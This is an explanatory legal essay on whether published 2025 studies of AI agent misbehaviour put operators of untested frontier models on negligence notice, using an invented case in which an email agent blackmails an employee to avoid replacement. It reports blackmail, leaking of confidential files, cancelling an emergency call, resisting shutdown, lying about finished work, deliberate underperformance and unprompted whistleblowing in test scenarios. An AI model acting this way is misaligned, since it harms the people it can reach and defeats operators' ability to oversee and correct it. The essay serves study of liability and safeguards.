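# Cross-developer studies of AI agent misbehaviour as legal notice to operators of every frontier model

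## The question and the legal terms it depends on

In negligence law, a business is liable for harm that a reasonable business in its position would have anticipated and taken care to prevent. AI agents have made that rule harder to apply. In 2025, researchers gave staged tasks to models from several developers and found that many would, under some conditions, blackmail people, sabotage work or resist shutdown. A business may run a model that those researchers didn't test, and may have read no such findings about it. Lawyers use "notice" to mean information that should alert a person to a risk. The dispute is whether findings about some frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) give notice about the rest.

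### The freight company

An invented case makes the question concrete. A freight company buys access to a language model, M, and sets it to work on the company's email. M reads the mailboxes, answers customers, books collections and chases late invoices, and nobody approves each message before it goes out. None of the 2025 studies tested M, and the document in which M's developer reports its own tests contains nothing about coercion. One Monday a manager writes that a rival product will replace M at the end of the week. M finds private messages in the mailbox of the employee who is arranging the change, and it writes to her, threatening to send them to her colleagues unless she cancels. She suffers a breakdown, spends three weeks in hospital and sues the freight company. (Workers' compensation law in most American states would restrict such a suit against her own employer. The case leaves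 that complication out.)

The freight company is the *operator*, the business or person who uses a model as an agent and decides its task, data and permissions. The term in statutes is often "deployer". The *developer* is the company that trained M and publishes its documentation. It is also the freight company's vendor. The document about M's tests is a *system card*, in which a developer reports a model's tests, known faults and safeguards at release.

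M works as an *agent*, which means it pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as email, files or code, without approval of each step. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, as the law firm Dickinson Wright notes in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, the legal scholar Abungu (2026) borrows a scale of autonomy from level 0 to level 4. At level 3, a person sets the objective and the agent works out how and when to act, which is roughly M's position in the freight office. M's threat is an example of *agentic misbehaviour*, harmful action that an agent chooses in pursuit of a goal and that its operator did not ask for.

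### Negligence, and where foreseeability enters

The employee cannot sue M because M is not a legal person. "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said at a congressional panel in October 2026 that Keith (2026) reported in *Panel*.

In Abungu's account, a negligence claim in the United States has five elements. The freight company must have owed the employee a duty of care. It must have breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would. The breach must in fact have caused her injury, so that she would have escaped harm without it. It must also be the proximate cause, meaning that the link between breach and injury is close enough for liability to be fair. And her injury must be one that the law recognises. Duty, breach and proximate cause all involve foreseeability, which is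 whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated this general kind of harm.

Duty is a question for the judge, and the states disagree about it. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty. Oregon in effect presumes a duty. Iowa and Nebraska also presume one but let strong policy reasons defeat it, while New York courts look closely at the facts of each case. Most states still treat foreseeability as relevant to duty. The freight company would do best in a state like New York, because a judge there could hold that nobody would have expected this injury and end the case before a jury heard it.

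At breach the jury takes over. Abungu lists what it weighs: how likely injury looked from the defendant's position, how severe it would be, and what precautions were available. Judge Learned Hand wrote those factors as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that a rule under which a person approves every message from M to a member of staff would cost the freight company $5,000 a year, and that a breakdown like the employee's costs $500,000. The company should have adopted the rule if a reasonable operator would have put the yearly chance of such an event above 1 per cent. Juries do not usually calculate like this, but the formula helps to locate the quarrel. Nobody disputes B or L very much. The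 parties disagree about P, and about whether tests on other companies' models should have raised the freight company's estimate of it.

To find a breach, courts do not require that the exact injury was foreseeable. For example, two friends who drive home equally drunk are equally negligent, even if one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Courts also judge a defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time, so the employee cannot rely on a study that appeared after the threat.

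*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) offers two candidates for the careless act, both from the law on people who delegate work. Negligent selection is a failure to take reasonable care in choosing who, or what, does the job. Negligent supervision is a failure to monitor and control it afterwards. The employee could plead both, arguing that the company chose M without looking into how models like it behave and then let it write to staff unchecked.

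The jury also decides proximate cause, which requires a closer match between risk and injury. A common test is whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". Recovery can fail if the type of injury was unforeseeable, if the harm arose through an unexpected chain of events, or if the victim was outside the zone of risk. If the jury finds the company careless only because an unsupervised agent might quote a customer the wrong price, the employee's claim may fail because blackmail is a different kind of harm.

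### Three kinds of notice

What a reasonable operator would have anticipated depends on what it knew, or on what the law treats it as having known.

*Actual notice* means that the defendant knew of the danger. If M had sent a menacing email during a trial run and the office manager had read it, the freight company would have had actual notice. The case is harder if the manager had only read the 2025 studies. Proof that she had read them would show she knew that other models had resorted to blackmail in tests, but whether she therefore knew of a danger in M would still be in dispute.

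Under *constructive notice*, the law treats a defendant as knowing what a reasonable person in its position would have known, even if nobody at the company had read anything. The employee would argue that a company handing all its correspondence to an autonomous system should have learned what researchers had published about such systems. The company would answer that a reasonable haulier reads the documentation of the product it buys, not the research literature.

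*Inquiry notice* lies between them. It applies when the defendant knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated, and the law then treats the defendant as knowing what the investigation would have shown. If the manager had seen one newspaper headline about blackmail by AI agents, she might have been obliged to question the vendor or run a trial in which M learned it would be replaced. If M would have threatened someone in that trial, the law treats the company as if it had known. Inquiry notice helps the employee very little if M would have behaved impeccably, because a proper investigation would have reassured the company.

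### The level of description

Whether the harm in the freight office was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. It is easy to foresee that an agent may act harmfully against its operator's wishes. *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026) reports that leaders of prominent AI companies have themselves said that even the most sophisticated safeguards may not prevent agents from taking actions their users did not authorise. Nobody could have foreseen that M would blackmail this particular employee, and if the law required foresight in that detail, hardly any injured person would win.

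Abungu expects the parties to exploit this, with plaintiffs framing the risk in general terms and defendants arguing that the particular chain of events was too remote or novel. Legal doctrine has no formula for choosing the right level of generality. Breach analysis tends to use the general description, while proximate cause analysis, and duty analysis in states like New York, tend to use the particular one. The outcome may also depend on who decides the case. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy, a practitioner, forecasts that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards, but no court has adopted this view.

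A description can be broad or narrow about the harm and, separately, about the product, and arguments about AI agents often confuse the two. The harm might be described as any injury, misuse of private information, or blackmail to avoid replacement, and the product as any AI agent, any frontier model, or M. "A frontier model may blackmail someone to avoid replacement" is narrow about the harm and broad about the product, while "M may do something its operator does not want" is broad about the harm and narrow about the product. The rules on breach and proximate cause set out above deal mainly with the harm, and they are fairly generous to plaintiffs. They provide much less guidance on whether evidence about one company's product counts against the user of another's, and the freight company's defence depends on that lack of guidance. The broad categories of harm that Abungu and other scholars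 favour would make the employee's task easier, but Abungu's own proposal covers personal-injury claims against developers and does not extend to operators.

Three positions follow from how much weight one gives to the product:

- **Class-wide notice:** findings about some frontier models give notice about all of them, so the freight company should have expected that M might behave in the same way.
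- **Model-specific notice:** only information about the model in use, or about one shown to be relevantly similar, gives notice, and the freight company had none.
- **A duty to ask and test:** the findings did not show that M was dangerous, but they obliged the freight company to question its vendor and try M out, and the law should charge it with whatever it would have learned.

### What courts have decided

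Courts have been unreceptive to companies that try to avoid responsibility for their own AI systems. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger $812.02 after its chatbot misdescribed the airline's bereavement fares. Air Canada had called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the argument that users can check the answers for themselves. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss claims against a chatbot's developer. The court also rejected the argument that the chatbot was a service and so lay outside product liability, according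 to Loughran and Jones's *Artificial intelligence on trial*. The order did not decide whether the allegations were true.

None of these decisions helps much with the freight company. The Air Canada and Google rulings concern whether false statements that a company put before the public were its own. *Garcia* concerns a developer and its own product. The pending suits, such as California's against OpenAI over its agents' attack on the AI hosting platform Hugging Face, also target developers.

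Press and legal-news coverage up to the start of December 2026 reports no ruling on whether published evaluations gave an operator notice of agentic misbehaviour, though a trial-court order could have gone unreported. For now, positions on the question rest on argument and on analogy with older cases.

### California's AB 316

One statute, California's AB 316, comes close to addressing the question. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it became section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence, so it covers the freight company as well as M's developer. Such a defendant may not assert as a defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

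The trade association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, feared that courts would read the bar on the autonomy defence as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify its effect on defences and evidence. As enacted, the section lets a defendant present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence of other parties' comparative fault. The bar may change little in practice, since the Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully.

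In a California court, the freight company could not defend itself by arguing that M acted on its own. It could still argue that no reasonable freight company would have expected M to blackmail anyone, and it could blame the developer for an incomplete system card. The drafting is a little odd, because foreseeability is ordinarily something a plaintiff must prove, not an affirmative defence, but the section does not expressly shift the burden of proof to the company.

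The forbidden argument may be hard to distinguish from the permitted one. The company cannot argue that "M decided this by itself", but it can probably argue that "nobody could have predicted that M would decide this", and much the same evidence would support both. A judge would have to let the company use M's unpredictability to show what it could have known, but not to disown the act.

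## What the 2025 studies tested and found in models from several developers

If the freight company argues that nobody could have predicted M's threat, the employee will point to research published before M made it. The most important research is four *cross-developer studies* from 2025, each of which ran the same test on models from several developers. The best known study staged almost exactly what happened in the freight office.

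### A fictional company and sixteen models

That study followed Anthropic's test of a single model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported in the model's system card that it had placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose him in about 84 per cent of runs, according to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*. A business that read the system card would not have learned how any other company's model behaved.

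In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues from Anthropic, University College London, the research-training programme MATS and the Canadian institute Mila published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested whether other developers' models would do the same. The newsletter article *Good Models, Bad Choices* lists the sixteen models they tested, which came from seven developers. Seven were Anthropic's (Claude Opus 4, Opus 3, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 3.6, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5), three were OpenAI's (GPT-4.5 preview, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o) and two were Google's (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The study's results for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI each depend on one model (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 3 Beta, respectively).

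In the main scenario, the model could read and send a fictional company's email and was assigned to promote American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that the company was turning to "a global perspective" and would replace the model immediately, and that the executive in charge was having an extramarital affair. Other details ruled out milder responses. For example, the model learned that the decision makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds.

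Lynch and colleagues counted a response as blackmail only if another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged it an attempt at blackmail and an automatic text search confirmed that the email went to the right address and contained threatening words. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that each run was a single turn, in which the model took in the material and produced one response, and that each published rate comes from 100 runs. M had been working through the freight company's mail for weeks, so the test closely resembles the events at the company but is less like the way M worked.

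The researchers also ran a control condition without the threat to the model or its goals, and the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. This result matters to both sides in the freight case because it suggests that an agent with access to compromising email usually won't exploit it, but also that an operator should be more careful when the agent's replacement has been announced.

### Blackmail rates, high and low

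Most press coverage repeated the rates VentureBeat reported for five models, and *Good Models, Bad Choices* adds a rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with lower rates received less attention. iAfrica gives 12 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, and Bowman and colleagues give 9 per cent for o3 and 1 per cent for o4-mini, two OpenAI models outside the main sixteen.

| Model | Developer | Version of the scenario | Blackmail rate |
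|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Standard | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | Standard | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Standard | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | Standard | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | Standard | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Standard | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Modified | 12% |
| o3 | OpenAI | Modified | 9% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | Modified | 1% |

The table is not a reliable ranking of the models. Lynch and colleagues changed the scenario for o3 and o4-mini because those models misread the original prompt and invented facts, and Bowman and colleagues warn that the resulting figures are not directly comparable with the others. Press coverage could also mislead a lawyer. Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*, gives DeepSeek-R1's 79 per cent as the lowest rate, but it is the lowest only among the five headline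 models. A VentureBeat caption gives a range of 65 to 96 per cent for leading models under both pressures.

A low blackmail rate also doesn't show that a model behaved well. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 didn't threaten the executive but emailed his wife about the affair, posing as an automated security system and falsely claiming that company policy required the notification. Bowman and colleagues say that models which avoided the expected misconduct often did something else wrong, and they mention self-serving fabrications by o3. Whether such runs count against a model depends on how one describes the harm, since the email to the wife wasn't blackmail but plainly misused private information.

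### Leaks and a death in the server room

One of the two other harms Lynch and colleagues tested was leaking information. In this scenario, the model worked for a military contractor and had access to confidential defence blueprints. All sixteen models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs when the company's new direction conflicted with their assigned goals, even if nobody threatened to replace them. This is the study's broadest result, but "at least some runs" is a weak threshold, because a model that leaked twice in a hundred runs would meet it.

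In the other, more extreme scenario, an executive was trapped in a server room during a life-threatening emergency, and the model could use a function meant for drills to cancel the automatic call for help. Most of the models cancelled the call in at least some runs when they faced both replacement and a conflict with the executive's plans. VentureBeat reports rates of up to 94 per cent. News Ghana attributes that figure to DeepSeek-R1, puts the average across models at about 60 per cent, and says Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the only model that consistently accepted its replacement. The researchers called the setup "extremely contrived" and said they didn't expect anyone to set up current models this way.

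The server-room result is notorious, but it adds less to a claim like the employee's than the leaking result does, because a freight company's email agent has no emergency call to cancel. Leaking is closer to ordinary business, since most agents with email access can send a confidential file to the wrong person.

### Separating the two pressures

In the main scenario, the company was about to replace the model, and the company's new direction conflicted with the model's mission. Lynch and colleagues also tested each pressure on its own, and either was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models.

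The version with replacement alone is closest to the freight office. The researchers told the model that a newer, better-performing model with the same objectives would take over, so replacement would not have harmed its mission. Models still blackmailed the executive. Some described self-preservation as critical in their written reasoning, and others questioned whether the new model would share their goals. In the leaking result, by contrast, models acted on a conflict of goals without any threat to themselves.

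An operator can't avoid these pressures entirely. Companies replace software all the time, and a change in business strategy may conflict with a goal already in an agent's instructions. But the operator can control whether the agent reads about such changes, what it can do in response, and what its instructions forbid.

When the researchers added instructions not to jeopardise human safety or use people's private affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent. Such an instruction costs an operator almost nothing, so omitting it is easy to call careless under Learned Hand's formula. But because blackmail still occurred in 37 per cent of tests, an operator who knew of the study could not reasonably treat the instruction as sufficient. Benjamin Wright, a co-author at Anthropic, told VentureBeat that the team had not tested other safeguards, such as having a person or a second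 model monitor the agent's output. He thought these were well placed to prevent the harm.

### What the researchers claimed and disclaimed

Lynch and colleagues drew a conclusion about the whole industry from the consistency across providers. They wrote that it was evidence against a quirk of one company's approach and "a sign of a more fundamental risk from agentic large language models". If the freight company's manager had read that sentence, she could hardly have said that the study concerned only the sixteen models it tested.

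The same authors had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. They wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and noted that real settings usually offer an agent other options, such as raising its concerns with a user. Lynch told VentureBeat that permission barriers largely kept mid-2025 systems from taking actions like those in the demonstrations. *Good Models, Bad Choices* went further and treated the results as corner cases.

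The claim is consistent with the disclaimers because it concerns which models might blackmail someone, while the disclaimers concern how often any of them would do so at work. In the negligence formula, the study gave the freight company a reason to set P above zero for M, but almost no help in estimating how far above zero it should be.

Wright said the research "helps us make businesses aware of these potential risks" where agents have broad permissions and nobody monitors them. The team recommended that a person approve any irreversible action, that agents see only the information they need, that operators assign goals carefully, and that monitors watch an agent's reasoning as it runs. The freight company gave M access to every mailbox and let it send messages without approval, so it followed neither of the first two recommendations.

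### Resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research, an independent AI safety organisation, ran a much simpler test than a blackmail scenario, in which a model could only carry on working or stop. Its preprint appeared on 13 September 2025, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2026), gives the fullest account of the test's numerical results, based on the 2026 version of the paper.

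Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that requesting another problem would run a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

Instructions changed those rates a great deal. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the instruction said to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task, and to 2 per cent when it gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". The placement of the instruction may also matter. News Ghana reports that Grok 4's rate rose to 97 per cent when the researchers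 moved the command to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes. If that figure is right, an operator who put a shutdown rule there, the obvious place for it, could have made resistance more likely.

Thorstad doubts that the study shows a general tendency to resist shutdown. When the researchers plainly told the models to accept shutdown, one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance, and he suggests that most of the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He also notes that the researchers had asked the models to finish a task and had given them no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. On that reading, the models were following the stronger of two conflicting instructions.

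Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested that explanation on three leading models. In Thorstad's account, resistance disappeared when they told the models how to comply with the shutdown, and also when they explained that its purpose was to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. That is surprising, because in *Agentic Misalignment* news of a replacement was enough to provoke blackmail. The experiments differ in too many ways for either to refute the other, but the contrast is a reason not to speak of one "survival drive" that operates in every setting.

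The number of developers the test covered is less clear than the number of models. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* (2025) adds Google's Gemini 2.5 to the three models above, and Live Science places it among those that resisted. An operator could learn from Palisade that an agent may carry on after someone tries to stop it. Foreseeing a threatening email from that requires a further inference, which a court might not make if it required an injury of "the same general nature" as the foreseeable risk.

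### Covert actions

Later in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published a study of *covert actions*. The term covers lying, withholding information, deliberately breaking rules, and underperforming on purpose in a test. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers judged current models incapable of full-blown scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal over time, so they studied covert actions as a measurable stand-in.

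The evaluation used 26 test setups with more than 180 environments in total. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13.0 per cent of the time and o4-mini 8.7 per cent. The researchers then trained both models to consult a written rule against covert action before responding. The rates fell to 0.4 and 0.3 per cent, though perhaps partly because the models recognised that they were being tested.

In a further experiment, the researchers also took a model with this safety training and trained it again for performance alone, which increased its deceptive actions. An operator who learns how often one version of a model acts deceptively therefore cannot assume that the rate holds for the next version.

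The findings covered more developers than those numbers suggest. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* names Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 among the models in which the researchers observed scheming. The Decoder also mentions reported early traces in the Grok and Llama families. Neither article gives a rate for a model from OpenAI's competitors. On this evidence, an operator of Gemini 2.5 Pro had reason to think that the model could deceive them, but no basis for estimating how often.

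### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests, so the results describe the models more than the products built on them.

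For its half, OpenAI (2025) used 13 multi-step environments designed with Apollo Research. In one, an agent can obtain a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and then finds that breaking the promise would produce a much better outcome. In another, the agent has an impossible programming task and can falsely report that it has finished. A third gives the agent a motive to plant subtle faults in evaluation code. The researchers ran each environment 100 times per model and checked whether the agent took a misaligned action and whether it lied about it afterwards.

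Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest average rates, while o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 with its reasoning switched on did worse. OpenAI reported "almost no difference between providers", even though its researchers had built nearly all the environments to catch OpenAI's own smaller models. Each company had both a relatively good and a relatively bad reasoning model, and every model did especially well in some environments and especially badly in others. Knowing whether a model came from Anthropic or OpenAI was therefore little help in predicting its score, and even a model's average could be a poor guide to how it would do on a particular task.

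Some runs were closer to ordinary office work than the blackmail was. Given an impossible sorting task, o3 claimed to have completed it. Claude Opus 4 got around a fixed limit on its computing resources and, when challenged, planned an explanation that would avoid admitting it. Most businesses that use agents rely on the agents' reports of finished work, and such a lie could hurt a customer even if no one had threatened the agent. However, OpenAI said that its stress tests were not "directly representative of real-world misbehavior".

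Anthropic's half was broader and relied less on numbers. Bowman and colleagues had a Claude-based agent stage thousands of simulated interactions with the six models, while another copy of Claude scored the transcripts. They warned that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. Much of what they found also lies outside agentic misbehaviour. For example, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated readily with simulated users who wanted help with drugs or weapons, but those users had asked for the harmful act.

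All six models occasionally blew the whistle without being told to, sending outsiders what they took to be evidence of serious wrongdoing. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 managed a city's water supply during a drought and found that luxury hotels were receiving over 200 times as much water per person as the slums. When the board moved to reverse its changes, GPT-4.1 emailed journalists and attached internal records. The setup encouraged this, because the system prompt stressed the model's autonomy and its files included a list of press contacts. Bowman and colleagues worried that a model might misjudge what it had read and blow the whistle by mistake.

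The researchers also compared the models in the blackmail, leaking and server-room scenarios from *Agentic Misalignment*. GPT-4.1 had roughly the same overall rate of harmful behaviour as the Claude Sonnet models, and GPT-4o's rate was close to Claude Haiku 3.5's. But they advised against using the scenarios to rank models, partly because Anthropic had built them around Claude's known weaknesses. They preferred to treat the results as "existence proofs" that all the models would behave harmfully when given certain prompts.

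Each side in the freight case can quote the researchers' overall conclusions. They saw concerning behaviour from every model in simulated settings, but found none of the six "egregiously misaligned". They also took some comfort in the models having been in public use for some time without major surprises.

### Which developers the studies covered

| Study | Published | Developers covered | Behaviour | Reported rates |
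|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynch and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment* | June 2025 | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Blackmail, leaking, letting an executive die | Blackmail: 79–96% for six models in the standard scenario, 1–12% for three in modified ones. Leaking: above zero for all sixteen. Lethal scenario: up to 94% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic exchange | August 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Broken promises, false reports, sabotage, whistleblowing | Almost no difference between the two developers on OpenAI's tests; whistleblowing occasional in all six models |
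| Palisade Research | September 2025 | Google, OpenAI and xAI among others | Resistance to shutdown | 88–95% for three models; 0–72% for the same three when told to allow shutdown |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | September 2025 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI; Meta and xAI also reported | Lying, withholding information, rule-breaking, deliberate underperformance | OpenAI's two models: 8.7–13.0% before special training, 0.3–0.4% after |

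OpenAI's models appear in all four studies, while Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are confirmed only in *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested one of each. *Agentic Misalignment* and the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic included no model from Mistral, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Zhipu AI's GLM, Amazon's Nova or Cohere's Command. These families don't appear in coverage of the Palisade and Apollo studies either, but that coverage lists only some of the models tested. Researchers have since run the blackmail scenario on other open models, with rates from 0 to 76 per cent in *TrustMI* (2026).

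Notice is hardest to prove against an operator whose model belongs to a family the studies didn't test. If M were a Gemini model, the employee could at least point to 2025 results for related models, but if M were a Kimi or Command model, she would have to persuade the court that tests on other companies' models should have worried a business that used none of them.

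## The case that the studies put operators of every frontier model on notice

If no researcher had tested M or any other model in its family, the employee would need an argument about frontier models in general. The argument for class-wide notice, in its strongest form, has five steps:

1. To find negligence, a court asks whether a reasonable person would have anticipated the general kind of harm that occurred. It doesn't require foresight of the details.
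2. In 2025, researchers found agentic misbehaviour, including blackmail and leaks of confidential files, in models from every developer they tested.
3. The findings were public, free to read and widely reported, so a reasonable business that hands its correspondence to an agent would have known of them.
4. When models from every developer tested have shown a fault, a reasonable person expects that an untested model of the same kind may have it too, unless there is some reason to think otherwise.
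5. A reasonable operator of any frontier model would therefore have anticipated agentic misbehaviour and guarded against it, even if the model's own system card contained nothing about it.

The fourth step is easy to overlook because anyone who says "frontier models blackmail people" has already assumed it. The second step depends on how one describes the harm. All sixteen models in *Agentic Misalignment* leaked confidential files in at least some runs, but the published blackmail rates cover models from only six of the seven developers. The employee would do better to describe the harm as misuse of confidential information in pursuit of the agent's own goals, which covers both leaking and blackmail.

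### Unpredictability as a design choice

The freight company could reply to the first step that nobody can foresee what an AI agent will do. Some legal scholars take that reply seriously. In Abungu's summary, Yavar Bathaee asks how a reasonable person could foresee the behaviour of a system when its own builders can't. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add that if nobody can forecast all the ways a system might cause harm, nobody can know which precautions would be enough.

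Abungu answers that developers chose this unpredictability. His argument starts from *abstraction*, the engineer's practice of describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and how they relate. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, treats water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output, and leaves out where the water comes from. A designer who leaves something out also makes an implicit claim about who is responsible for it.

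Developers of language models use transformers, networks with billions of interacting parameters, because these perform better than designs a person can follow, such as decision trees or sets of written rules. By doing so, they give up much of their ability to explain what the model does. They make a similar trade-off for autonomy. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the model find its own way to earn it, so they can't specify how it will handle every situation. Abungu calls these decisions *abstraction choices* and concludes that a developer shouldn't escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that it built in.

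Courts have used similar reasoning about evidence. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), which Abungu cites, two hunters fired carelessly towards the same man, and he couldn't prove whose shot had hit him. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that his shot hadn't caused the injury.

Abungu considers three objections. The first is that opacity comes from the technology itself, since large models develop abilities that nobody designed. He replies that building such models is a form of abstraction, applied to something very complex, and that developers could draw its boundaries more thoughtfully. The second is that AI companies spend heavily on making their models interpretable. He regards that work as a late repair, secondary to performance. The third is that the whole industry builds models this way, which suggests that the method is reasonable. He replies that courts have often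 found an industry's customs careless.

His reply to the first objection is the least convincing. No decision tree could run a freight company's correspondence, so M's developer had little choice but to build an opaque product or none at all. Choosing an opaque design makes it foreseeable that the product will sometimes surprise people, but the employee still needs the studies to show that blackmail in particular was foreseeable.

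Abungu's argument concerns developers, and the freight company didn't choose M's architecture or training. But the company did choose to let M read every mailbox and send messages without approval, so part of the argument could apply to it too. Abungu doesn't extend the argument this way, but doing so seems fair, because a company that removes human approval to save money can't easily argue that nobody could have known what the agent would send.

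### A category of harm that names no model

Abungu's proposal follows the stages of a negligence claim. First, courts should keep their rules where they already favour plaintiffs, as in Oregon. Second, they should replace detailed factual inquiries at the duty stage with a broad category of foreseeable harm. Third, they should leave breach and proximate cause to juries, who would still examine the facts of each case.

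The proposed category covers any personal injury, to any plaintiff, from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an agent the defendant developed. An agent is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what people intended. In states like Iowa, where policy reasons can defeat a presumed duty, Abungu would accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security or a serious risk to other people's safety.

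He illustrates this with a hospital whose agent schedules operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list. The patient dies and his estate sues the developer. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this precise interaction between its planning software and the hospital's data, and a judge might end the case before trial. Under Abungu's category, the estate would not have to show that the scheduling error was predictable to reach a jury, which would then decide whether the developer had been careless. There is some precedent for such a change in Kentucky, where courts moved to a more categorical approach because judges had been dismissing too many claims before trial.

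Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, two other tort scholars, object to removing foreseeability from the duty stage. They argue that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries can't make anyone more careful, since nobody can guard against what they can't anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that making duty easier to establish might encourage more transparent designs. The objection has also lost some force for agentic misbehaviour since 2025, because the studies gave developers something definite to guard against.

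The category is not tied to any particular model, so a court that adopted it would treat misalignment as a foreseeable risk of every autonomous agent, without asking whether anyone had tested the agent in the case. In effect, the court would accept class-wide notice at the duty stage. The employee's breakdown could count as a personal injury, because Abungu includes injuries to mental well-being.

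But all this would help her mainly against M's developer. Duty is probably the easiest part of her claim against the freight company, because employers already owe their staff a duty of care. Breach is harder to prove because she must show what a reasonable operator would have anticipated, and Abungu proposes no change to the law on breach.

### What an operator has to foresee

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) deals with breach and expressly includes operators. Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues that an operator need only foresee the category of harm. Anyone who decides to rely on an AI agent can foresee that it will sometimes produce harmful output. Relying on one is therefore like any other decision to run a risk, and courts have long judged whether such decisions were reasonable.

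On this view, the operator must choose an agent suited to the job and supervise it carefully. Supervision can mean reviewing every output, checking only the notable ones, or looking over the agent's work in general. If no useful supervision is possible, a court should focus on the operator's decisions to use the agent and to keep using it. The freight company could easily have supervised M, since a person can read an email before it goes out.

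Herbosch doesn't think that using AI raises the standard of care. In his view, an operator's duty comes from its relationship with the victim, like a doctor's duty to a patient, and that relationship already sets the standard. He would relax the standard slightly for people who oversee repetitive tasks, because human attention fades and frequent warnings make people careless. These points help the freight company a little, but the allowance for fading attention doesn't fit its case, because nobody was overseeing M.

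Herbosch's examples of foreseeable harm are wrong analyses and car crashes, which are errors in a narrow task. Blackmail is different because an agent may do it competently and on purpose. He also warned that greater autonomy might make even the category of harm unpredictable. An operator could quote that warning in its defence, but it appeared in April 2025, two months before *Agentic Misalignment*. Perhaps few businesses could have named blackmail as a risk of email agents that April, but anyone who followed AI news could have done so by the end of June.

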